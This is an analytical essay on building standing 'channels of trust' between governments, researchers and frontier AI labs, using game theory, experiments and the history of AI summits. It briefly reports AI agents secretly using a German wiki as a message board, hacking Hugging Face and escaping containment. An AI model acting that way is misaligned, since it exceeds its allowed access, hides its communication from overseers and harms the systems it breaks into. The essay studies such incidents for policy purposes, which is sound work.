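# Lasting channels of trust between governments, researchers and frontier AI labs

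## What is a channel of trust, and who wants one for AI?

A small number of companies, usually called frontier labs, develop AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments have to decide what to do about those models, and outside researchers study how they might fail. Both groups depend heavily on what the labs choose to tell them. Some people who work on international AI safety expect this arrangement to work badly in a crisis, so they want governments, researchers and labs to set up permanent working relationships before one happens. AI Safety Connect, an organisation in the field, calls these "channels of trust".

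A channel of trust here means an arrangement through which named people in different organisations regularly exchange information under agreed rules. A hotline that two officials test every month is one example. Meeting at a conference and exchanging cards is not enough, even if the officials get on well.

### What each party has that the others lack

AI labs usually find things out first. In one case, a few private companies knew of weaknesses in some of the world's encryption before most of the people relying on it did. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, but that this meant no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Within days OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their part in it. Their unreleased models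 had found the weaknesses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, and the two companies will not publish their methods. They are also hurrying to replace their own security systems by 2027, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes a reason: "American labs are not the only research labs."

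Labs are also the first to know about their own failures. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. Journalists had already broken the story when the company said that such incidents call for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

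Governments have the power to compel labs. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models briefly, and OpenAI agreed to offer its next models first to government-approved partners (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Governments also keep some knowledge to themselves. The White House has decided not to release its framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that this frustrated outsiders who want to know what the tests are.

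Yet officials can know very little about what happens inside a lab. In September 2026, the US senator Richard Blumenthal had to write to OpenAI to ask for a list of all the incidents in which its agents had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026). A senator's letter is partly for the public, but nothing in this one suggests that he already had the answer. The part of government closest to the technology is the AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* describes one such institute, which tests models before and after release, has staff attack them to find weak points, and offers free software that lets other evaluators run similar tests.

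Independent and academic researchers don't have the labs' models or governments' power, but they have methods, and they have less to lose than a company by publishing an unwelcome result. They can also meet colleagues from rival countries without committing anyone to anything. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, would like to see a bargain in which scientists commit to sharing what they know with politicians, and politicians work towards agreement on what is unacceptable. Researchers' main problem is lack of access, since a finding about last year's public model may reveal little about the one a lab is testing this week.

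### Trust, verification and the tracks of diplomacy

Trust between organisations means expecting another party to keep to an arrangement when it could gain by breaking it. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave an example in New Delhi in February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he suggested that a common framework for reporting AI incidents might grow into an international response centre. The centre would pass alerts between governments and labs, and companies that reported in good faith would face no commercial or legal penalty. A lab that reported a near miss on those terms would be trusting regulators not to use the report against it, even though some might want to.

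(Politicians often mean something different by the word, namely the public's confidence in AI products. When Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in 2025 that trust "has to be earned", she was talking about that.)

Verification means checking what a party does, so that others rely less on its word. For example, a safety institute can run its own tests on a model rather than trust the lab's summary of the lab's tests. Verification and trust can partly substitute for each other. But a lab that gives testers access has to believe they will keep its secrets, so verification tends to need a little trust to get started.

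In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each has a reason not to. Suppose every lab would prefer that all labs test new models for three months longer. A lab that does this alone loses three months to its competitors, so none of them does it. At the same New Delhi session, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, described the labs as caught in a "cut-throat race".

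Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials. For example, Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that shortly before the Chinese president's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Track 2 talks involve only people outside government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series listed in Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, have brought scientists together in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Track 1.5 talks include both groups. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* advertised a closed workshop in Singapore, co-hosted by a government agency, and sought experts from "eastern and western" frontier labs, though it named no companies.

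### Who is asking for channels

The heads of frontier AI labs are among those who want channels of trust. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each speaker proposed at a Security Council meeting on AI that France convened on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share information about new vulnerabilities and threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a shared reporting mechanism and a common definition of an AI incident. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Clément Delangue, who runs the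 platform, suggested making companies hand over the full record of what their agents did.

These are different requests. Altman's secure channels come closest to a standing relationship, while Delangue's proposal would work even with a lab that nobody trusted.

Governments are split. Britain's foreign secretary promised at the same meeting to put AI at the heart of the country's G20 presidency, and his French counterpart compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. The United States seems to object much more to global institutions than to two governments warning each other. Washington was talking to Beijing about notification in the same month, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security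 Council* (2026) lists a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments.

### The claim in its original form

AI Safety Connect made the case for lasting channels a year earlier. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who had co-founded the think tank The Future Society, started the organisation in early 2025. In a press release that September, published by Electronics Media as *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks*, Miailhe described its mission as building "lasting channels of trust and cooperation" that would connect frontier labs with governments and researchers. He wanted to create "the infrastructure for collective action" rather than hold a single day's event, so that the world could respond together once AI reached dangerous thresholds.

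That packs in three propositions, and someone could accept one without the next:

- The risks of advanced AI need collective action.
- Collective action needs trust that the parties have built beforehand.
- Only standing arrangements build that trust.

The need for collective action has the widest support. OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. But some problems need collective action more than others. No single company can replace the world's vulnerable encryption, but OpenAI could have disclosed the wiki incident by itself on the day it found out.

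The need for prior trust is more contentious. In the letter, Blumenthal argues for mandatory independent audits, which a lab must undergo whether or not it trusts the auditor. The Commerce Department also did not need Anthropic's trust to get two models withdrawn. Anyone who thinks law and inspection can provide most of the oversight needed will see relationships as helpful but not necessary.

The claim that only standing arrangements build trust is stronger than what Miailhe said, but it is the version worth testing because it would justify permanent bodies over occasional summits. Cormann instead attributes trust to including all the relevant parties and relying on objective evidence, and a well-run temporary process might do both.

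### What AI Safety Connect has done

AI Safety Connect first met in Paris in February 2025, around the AI Action Summit, one of a series of government summits on AI. It met again on 25 September 2025 at the UN's headquarters, during the General Assembly. The missions of Singapore, Canada and Brazil co-hosted the second meeting with the UN Development Programme, and the organisers expected about 100 people. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* is an outside account of the day. Ministers from Finland and Singapore spoke, as did Bengio and Aguirre. Later panels paired Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum, the large American developers' joint safety body, with a Chinese cloud company, and a Singaporean official with an academic from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Attendance was by invitation, and the organisers had chosen a good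 range of people who might one day need to contact each other.

AI Safety Connect then held a much smaller event, the *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025), in New York on 13 October 2025. It invited at most ten people, including safety researchers from frontier labs. There were two working sessions, of 30 and 45 minutes. One covered what makes safety coordination between labs work and what blocks communication, and the other covered how to define and verify "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. The Chatham House Rule applied, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. They spoke for themselves, not their employers, and did not discuss proprietary details. Those terms make it easier for lab employees to attend, but they also mean that participants could not make commitments on behalf of their labs.

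AI Safety Connect held another large event in New Delhi on 18 February 2026, during India's AI summit, with around 250 people and nine panel sessions. ANI's *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) lists the Dutch prime minister and the director of the European AI Office among the speakers, and panellists from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A side workshop on unacceptable risks had a larger share of government officials. AI Safety Connect named the head of Japan's AI safety institute, Denmark's technology ambassador and an adviser from Brazil's foreign ministry as participants. An industry session and a panel with ministers followed on the next two days.

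AI Safety Connect presents itself as a neutral place to meet, and it lists four funders for its day in New Delhi. Founders or co-founders of three of them (the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the Future of Life Institute) also spoke at its events that week, and one of these speakers, Tallinn, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence. This is not improper, and the funding is public, but a lab that opposes a slowdown, or a government that dislikes global governance, might hesitate to call the venue neutral.

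The Singapore workshop came closest to the kind of channel Miailhe had described. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which houses the country's AI safety institute, co-hosted it with support from a French safety centre and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The event page lists 52 attendees and two 70-minute sessions, one on communication pathways and one on stress-testing safety thresholds. The stated aim was to build a shared vocabulary and "relational trust" ahead of the second Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from many countries agree on. The second edition has since appeared (Singapore AISI, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026), but it is hard to tell from outside whether an afternoon's workshop made any difference to it.

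All of this is convening, and Miailhe described it that way in New Delhi. He outlined a global meeting every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the General Assembly, with some training and some closed-door trust-building. That is more regular than most diplomacy on AI, and people who keep coming back will get to know each other. But Hugging Face was hacked in July, between the February meeting and the next scheduled one, and a series of events has no obvious way to handle an incident between meetings unless the people who met there have set up something of their own.

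Evidence that they have would be the most useful thing the organisation could publish. Its event pages list who was invited and what they were meant to discuss. In New Delhi, Miailhe said that results from that week's closed dialogues with senior industry figures would come out soon, and he announced a fourth edition at the General Assembly in New York. Confidential meetings can still produce a written record. Concordia AI co-hosted a closed workshop on safety testing for just over 20 specialists in Singapore in December 2024, and published a summary of the common views under the same Chatham House Rule, with no names attached.

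## Does collective action require trust first?

The case for lasting channels assumes that the parties must trust each other before they can act together. That could mean that cooperation is impossible without trust, or only that trust makes it more likely. Or the order may be reversed, with parties coming to trust each other by cooperating. If cooperation is impossible without trust, building trust must come first, but if trust merely helps, officials must weigh time spent on channels against time spent on inspections, laws and treaties.

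### A game with two players

Two frontier labs, or two governments, might each have to choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives one party's payoff, and the other party faces the same numbers.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both parties like mutual restraint best. But a party that restrains itself alone gets nothing, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to show restraint. If that chance is p, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed 2/3. A lab that puts the chance at 60% will race, although it would prefer that neither did. If the other lab reasons the same way, each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

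Now suppose the two set up a warning channel, so that a party restraining alone learns early that the other is racing and can limit its losses. Its payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1. The expected payoff from restraint is now 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which exceeds the 2 + p expected from racing whenever p is above 1/2. The lab that put the chance at 60% will now restrain, though it trusts its rival no more than before. A channel can therefore help without building trust, because it reduces what a lab loses if its rival races.

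If racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, no level of trust is enough to make restraint the better choice in a single round. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint is worth 4p, which exceeds that only if p is greater than 2, and a probability can't be, so even a lab that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. The warning channel doesn't help, because it makes restraint worth 1 + 3p, which is always less than 2 + 3p. The parties would need something that changes the payoff from racing, such as a penalty or the prospect of dealing with each other again.

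Game theorists call the version with 5 a prisoner's dilemma, and the version with 3 a stag hunt or trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. A state that won the race might lose control of the AI, so it has selfish reasons to prefer that both sides hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. That is plausible for the most dangerous systems, provided that leaders believe in the danger. It is less plausible for ordinary competition, where a lab that skips extra testing probably gains customers and usually causes no disaster.

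The parties may also disagree about which game they are playing. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Amodei's view that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. They also interviewed George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, who said that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. If Beijing thinks Washington would rather win than have both sides hold back, it will expect Washington to race even if Washington promises not to.

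### Why cheap assurances fail

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) gives the standard account of how a party can prove its good intentions, which is by sending a costly signal. A promise doesn't work, because a party that planned to break it would make the same promise. A signal works only if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take the risk of sending it. Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral troop withdrawals from Europe at the end of the Cold War are a good example, since a leader who planned to expand would have had little reason to make them.

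Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of the model. Players are either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, or hostile, preferring the reverse. A benign player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for exploiting the other, while a hostile player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for exploiting. Either type gets 0 if neither player cooperates and −1 if exploited. The first round multiplies these payoffs by a factor s, and the second uses them in full. Each player knows only the probability t that the other is benign, which is what Kydd means by trust.

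A hostile player can bluff by cooperating in the first round. This reduces its payoff by s, whatever the other player does, but it may win over a benign partner and exploit them in the second round, which is worth 2t on average. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile if s is less than 2t. In that case hostile players cooperate too, so cooperation in the first round doesn't show that a player is benign.

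A benign player who cooperates in the first round gains s if the partner is benign and loses s if the partner is hostile. It also expects cooperation in the second round to be worth 2t on average, where t is the probability that the partner is benign. It will therefore cooperate in the first round as long as s(1 − 2t) is less than 2t. If t is 1/3, first-round cooperation reliably signals good intentions when s is between 2/3 and 2. Below that range, hostile players bluff by cooperating too, and above it, benign players find cooperation too risky.

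Some such range exists for any t above zero. This is the most hopeful part of the theory, because it implies that any two benign parties can reassure each other, however suspicious they are. But the range gets very narrow. If t is 1/10, s has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and no government knows its own payoffs that precisely, let alone its rival's.

By this logic, a lab reveals little about its intentions by sending someone to a workshop under the Chatham House Rule, since a lab that meant to hide its failures could do the same. It reveals more by letting outsiders test a model and publish the results without a lab veto, because a lab with something to hide has more to lose from that.

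### What people do in experiments

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round game with 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small amounts of real money. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. As the theory implies, cooperation was a weak signal when little was at stake in the first round. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85%.

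Pairs of benign players did best at middling stakes, again as the theory predicts, but overall they did much worse than predicted. Even at the best stakes, just over 40% of these pairs cooperated in the second round. The highest rate in any single condition was 54%, when each player had a two-thirds chance of facing a benign partner. When the chance was one third, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Many players were too pessimistic, which hurt their own payoffs. In one high-trust condition, opening with cooperation was worth $0.91 on average and opening with defection $0.65, yet many benign players defected.

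So low trust hurt cooperation more than Kydd's theory predicts, but did not make it impossible. The experiment also supports the idea that cooperation can produce trust. Players grew more confident in a partner who had just cooperated, especially when cooperating had been riskier.

Psychologists have studied simpler games for much longer. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) pooled 212 results from experiments run in 28 countries between 1960 and 2011. In every game, players chose simultaneously whether to cooperate, and defecting always paid the individual more, as when racing alone pays 5. Some researchers had asked players what they expected their partners to do, while others had used questionnaires about whether people in general deserve trust.

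Expectations about the partner had a correlation of 0.58 with cooperation, which is high for psychology and corresponds to about a third of the variation in behaviour. A generally trusting disposition had a correlation of only 0.26, corresponding to about 7% of the variation. This is mildly encouraging for channels, because they help people learn about particular counterparts rather than become more trusting in general.

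Trust mattered more when interests clashed more sharply. Balliet and Van Lange's index of conflict divides the gain from mutual cooperation (over mutual defection) by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so a lower number means a sharper conflict. In the racing game with 5, the index is (4 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. The correlation was 0.65 among experiments with an index of 0.33 and 0.45 among those with an index of 0.50. Whether people played once or repeatedly made no difference, but the correlation was higher between individuals (0.60) than between groups (0.43).

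When a party always does better by defecting, expecting a partner to cooperate is not a selfish reason to cooperate. Many people evidently want to return cooperation even when they would gain more by defecting, as long as nobody exploits them. It isn't clear that a company with investors would do the same.

The link between trust and cooperation may also not be causal, because people who already intend to cooperate may assume that others are like them. Balliet and Van Lange accept that this may explain part of the link but doubt that it explains most of it. People's social motives correlate only modestly (0.32) with what they expect of others, and experiments that directly changed people's expectations also changed how much those people cooperated.

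The results for groups are the most relevant to states and firms, and they are the least encouraging. Balliet and Van Lange describe an experiment in which researchers led groups to see each other as similar. The groups then expected more cooperation from each other and tended to take advantage of it. Likewise, an official who persuades a rival government that his side will hold back could be giving it a reason to speed up.

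Players in the games also knew the payoffs and faced the same ones, whereas nobody knows what winning the race would be worth, and governments can compel labs but not the reverse. Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers are more practised at strategy than students, they might cooperate more often, but the direction of the results should still hold. It seems reasonable to accept the direction of both studies' results and ignore the exact percentages. Trust makes cooperation more likely, though probably by less between organisations than between people.

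### Cooperating without trust

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod argues that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". He points to the trenches of the First World War. In 1915 soldiers could easily have shelled the ration wagons behind the enemy's lines, but they mostly didn't, because the enemy would then have shelled theirs. They did not need to like or trust the men opposite, and they held back against their own commanders' orders. This restraint lasted because the same small units faced each other for long periods and could retaliate.

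This is a strong argument that cooperation is possible without trust. But Axelrod says each side must detect violations before they add up to something that retaliation can't undo. Soldiers know at once when someone shells their road, but a lab or government could train a dangerous model for months without a rival noticing. If the model gave it a decisive lead, the rival's retaliation would come too late.

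Stiles's *Trust and Hedging in International Relations* examines Europe's microstates over several centuries and finds that most of them hedge, accepting only agreements that let them opt out, give them a large say in joint decisions, or expire after a time. Stiles concludes that trust is neither essential for cooperation nor a guarantee of safety. An opt-out clause, much like the warning channel in the game, improves the position of a party that finds itself cooperating alone.

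Verification can also make cheating less rewarding. In the version where racing alone yields 5, suppose that inspectors have a chance q of catching a breach early enough for the other party to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. Racing against a restrained party then yields 5 − 3q on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once q exceeds 1/3. Restraint is the better choice if p exceeds 2(1 − q)/(1 + q). If inspectors catch half of all breaches, p has to exceed 2/3. If they catch nine in ten, p has to exceed only about 11%, and if they catch every breach, the parties don't need to trust each other.

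Arms control is the usual precedent for collective action without trust. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an AI version of the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear weapons intensively because they did not trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also aims for agreements that don't depend on trust, and assumes a state might spend billions of dollars evading the checks.

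Nobody knows what q would be for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that the field has yet to examine many questions of implementation in detail. The parties would also have to agree on how good the inspectors were, and a state that suspected the monitoring equipment would again have to rely on trust. Enforcing cooperation does not necessarily create trust that lasts after enforcement ends. Balliet and Van Lange cite experiments in which trust and cooperation fell after researchers stopped rewarding or penalising players to make them cooperate. A verification regime that lapsed after ten years might leave the parties more suspicious than before.

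Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, argues that some cooperation needs neither trust nor inspectors. He told Lim and Kok in September 2026 that the alert mechanism the United States and China are discussing does not require strategic mutual trust first, only recognition that both sides are vulnerable. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis, when either could misjudge the other.

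The timing supports him. On 8 September, American agencies formally accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. Twelve days later, the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety. Distrust did not stop the talks, though talks are still far from restraining anyone.

Sun's argument is weaker on what happens once someone uses the line. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. Washington would say the same if the break-in had been deliberate. Shared vulnerability gives both sides a reason to talk, but Beijing still has to decide whether to believe Washington.

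George Chen told Lim and Kok that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built", which seems to be the opposite of Sun's view. But he was thinking of harder subjects, such as the use of AI in weapons, and the two positions are fairly compatible. Rivals can start with an alert line because it requires little of them and benefits both. If each side uses it honestly even when that is embarrassing, they will have some basis for going further.

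### Political will and crises

Some advocates who brief officials on AI risk think the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than distrust. Many of the officials they meet do not believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Such an official would see little harm in both sides racing, and might well prefer it to mutual restraint. A government that thinks this way has no collective action problem to solve, and could trust its rivals completely and still not want to restrain itself. Advocates can also point to cheap, familiar precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, that governments have not made compulsory, for reasons that have little to do with distrust between countries.

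Trust seems to help only parties that already want the same outcome. But persuading each government separately to want mutual restraint is not enough either, because in the version of the game with 3, both parties want it and can still end up racing.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that only a crisis may make rapid progress politically feasible, because leaders could then no longer ignore the consequences of inaction. Recent events fit this loosely. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026 but did not formalise it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and the dialogue was in place by 20 September. But the presidents were due to meet again that week, which may have mattered as much as the hack.

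Advocates reply that people will treat a crisis as one more cyberattack unless they recognise it as a warning about AI and have some idea of what to do next. Kydd's route to trust also needs an earlier round at lower stakes, which governments that first contact each other during an emergency will not have had. They may badly want to cooperate by then, but have only a few hours to decide whether a stranger is telling the truth.

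## Why would a standing body do more than a summit?

A standing body, with its own staff, schedule and mandate between meetings, should let officials judge each other by their record before an emergency. Its members deal with each other repeatedly, so they know whom to call and each has something to lose by lying. Its files remain when ministers and lab employees change jobs, as they often do. Its staff can also spend months on work that nobody could do at a two-day summit, such as testing a model in nine languages.

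In game theorists' models, the benefit of dealing repeatedly depends on how soon the other party notices cheating, and meetings don't necessarily make that happen sooner.

### The same game every quarter

In a single round, when racing alone had the highest payoff, restraint was never the better choice, however much the labs trusted each other. Repetition can change that. Suppose two labs choose between restraint and racing every quarter. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a lab that races alone gets 5. Let d be the weight a lab puts on the next quarter's payoff compared with this quarter's. A patient lab that expects the rivalry to last for years has a d close to 1, while a lab that thinks the race could be over by the summer has a much lower one.

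If both labs hold back for good, each gets 4 + 4d + 4d² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − d). If one starts racing in secret, the other takes k quarters to notice, and cooperation then ends permanently, the cheat gets 5 in each of the first k quarters and 2 in every quarter after that. This adds up to (5 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d). Restraint holds if 4 is at least 5 − 3dᵏ, which means dᵏ must be at least 1/3.

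| A breach shows after | k | Restraint holds if d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 0.33 |
| Half a year | 2 | 0.58 |
| One year | 4 | 0.76 |
| Two years | 8 | 0.87 |

A lab that sees a 30% chance each quarter that the contest will end and make later payoffs irrelevant has a discount factor d of 0.7, if it has no other reason to discount the future. If cheating is detected within a quarter, it is worth the equivalent of 2.9 a quarter, compared with 4 for restraint. If it is detected only at a yearly meeting, it is worth about 4.3, so the lab cheats.

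Meetings help here only if they reveal breaches. AI Safety Connect's plan to meet every six months would lower the threshold to 0.58 if each lab learned at every meeting what the others had been doing. The labs wouldn't learn this at a workshop where nobody discusses proprietary details. An inspector with permanent access could shorten the delay in discovering breaches, even without meetings.

Repetition also doesn't guarantee restraint. If each lab expects the other to race every quarter, its best response is to race too. And because cooperation ends for good after a breach, a single false alarm can destroy an arrangement that both sides wanted to keep. A standing body could help because someone could ask about a suspicious data centre before either side gave up on the deal, though the answer would still need checking.

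### Talking once and talking often

In experiments, talk that binds nobody makes a large difference to how people act when they can gain by cheating, though in theory it should make none. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, put students in groups of eight and gave each student tokens to invest in every round. They could invest in a market that paid a fixed return or in a shared resource, like a fishery, whose return fell as the group put more in. Each player therefore gained by investing more in the shared resource than was good for the group. Players chose privately, and after each round they saw the group's total but not who had invested what.

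Groups that never talked earned about a fifth of the most they could have made from the resource. Groups that could talk face to face once, partway through, and then went back to deciding privately earned a little over half. Groups that could talk again before each later round earned nearly three quarters. This is good evidence for meeting often, since the only difference between the last two kinds of group was whether people could come back, complain about cheating and renew their agreement.

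But the most successful groups talked only once. They used that conversation to set up their own system of fines, and earned about nine tenths of the maximum even after paying for it. Players who could fine each other but not talk did much worse. An earlier version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* reports that fishers, irrigators and herders have also repeatedly organised themselves, watched each other and punished rule-breakers.

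So one summit that set up monitoring and penalties might do more than a permanent forum for discussion. Unlike labs and governments, the students saw the total after every round, so they knew at once that someone had cheated, even if they didn't know who.

### What the summits left behind

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023, and some led to standing bodies, so we can compare how well each has lasted. The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and both the United States and China signed its declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain set up its AI safety institute the same month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and count similar organisations in ten other countries. The Bletchley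 summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Bengio.

In Seoul in May 2024, companies made safety commitments and governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the network as building on the Seoul statement.

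The Paris summit of February 2025 is the best argument against relying on summits. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the discussion of risk as "excised". Organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the final declaration does not mention the report. The declaration referred to a few upcoming summits but did not secure a succession of them.

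Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris AI summit agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that Britain objected that the text was too vague on global governance and did not address national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

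A host government with other priorities could push risk off a summit's agenda for two days, but it could not stop work that had its own staff and timetable. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries published the next edition of the safety report in early February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The institutes' network also kept working and met again in New Delhi.

### How the institutes' network has changed

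Most things about the network have changed since its launch, but its members are still Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members.

The United States was the first chair. NIST, the American standards agency, listed four priorities in its fact sheet on the November 2024 launch: research, testing, common approaches to interpreting tests, and inclusion. Governments and philanthropies also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. About a third of the money was to come through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

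In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the new name as part of a trend. Britain's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that February, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* noted, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

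American aims changed as well as the name. The 2024 mission statement referred to a common technical understanding of AI safety risks. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American centre describes its purpose in the network as technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. Members with different aims can probably still agree on how to measure a model, but they would find it harder to agree on what to do about a dangerous one.

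The joint tests show the change most clearly. The network has published three, and the United States is not among the participants listed for the second and third in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

| Published | Led by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One Meta model's general knowledge, invented facts and languages |
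| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

The third exercise was the largest. In the part Singapore led, participants gave agents about 1,500 tasks, with some 1,200 software tools, in nine languages. The better of the two models behaved safely in about 57% of cases in its best language, and the other in about 35%. In an earlier exercise, where models only had to converse, the best rates reached about 99%, although the models and topics were different. Participants also tried AI models as graders, which disagreed with human graders about a quarter of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

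In the cybersecurity part, which Britain led, the two agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults can make an agent look less capable than it is.

This is useful work, and a good example of memory surviving changes of staff and government. The first exercise showed that small differences in method can have a large effect on results. The organisers of the third built their work around that finding, without the country that had co-led the first. But they hid the models' names and concentrated on methods rather than results. The network makes its members better at testing, but it does not show whether any particular lab or government is keeping a promise, so it would not change k in the repeated game.

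Since then the network has mostly worked on guidance. After San Diego, members published their points of agreement and five examples of open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each written a paper on one of the five. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported that the network had also finished its first guide to best practice. Advocates of a permanent body hope for this kind of steady progress between meetings.

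The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is also slow. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software can grade, mostly of capability. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or measurements of how a model is inclined to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for agents, and the network plans to give them particular attention next. But by the time the guide came out, a year had passed since the network's own exercise on agents, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that same month.

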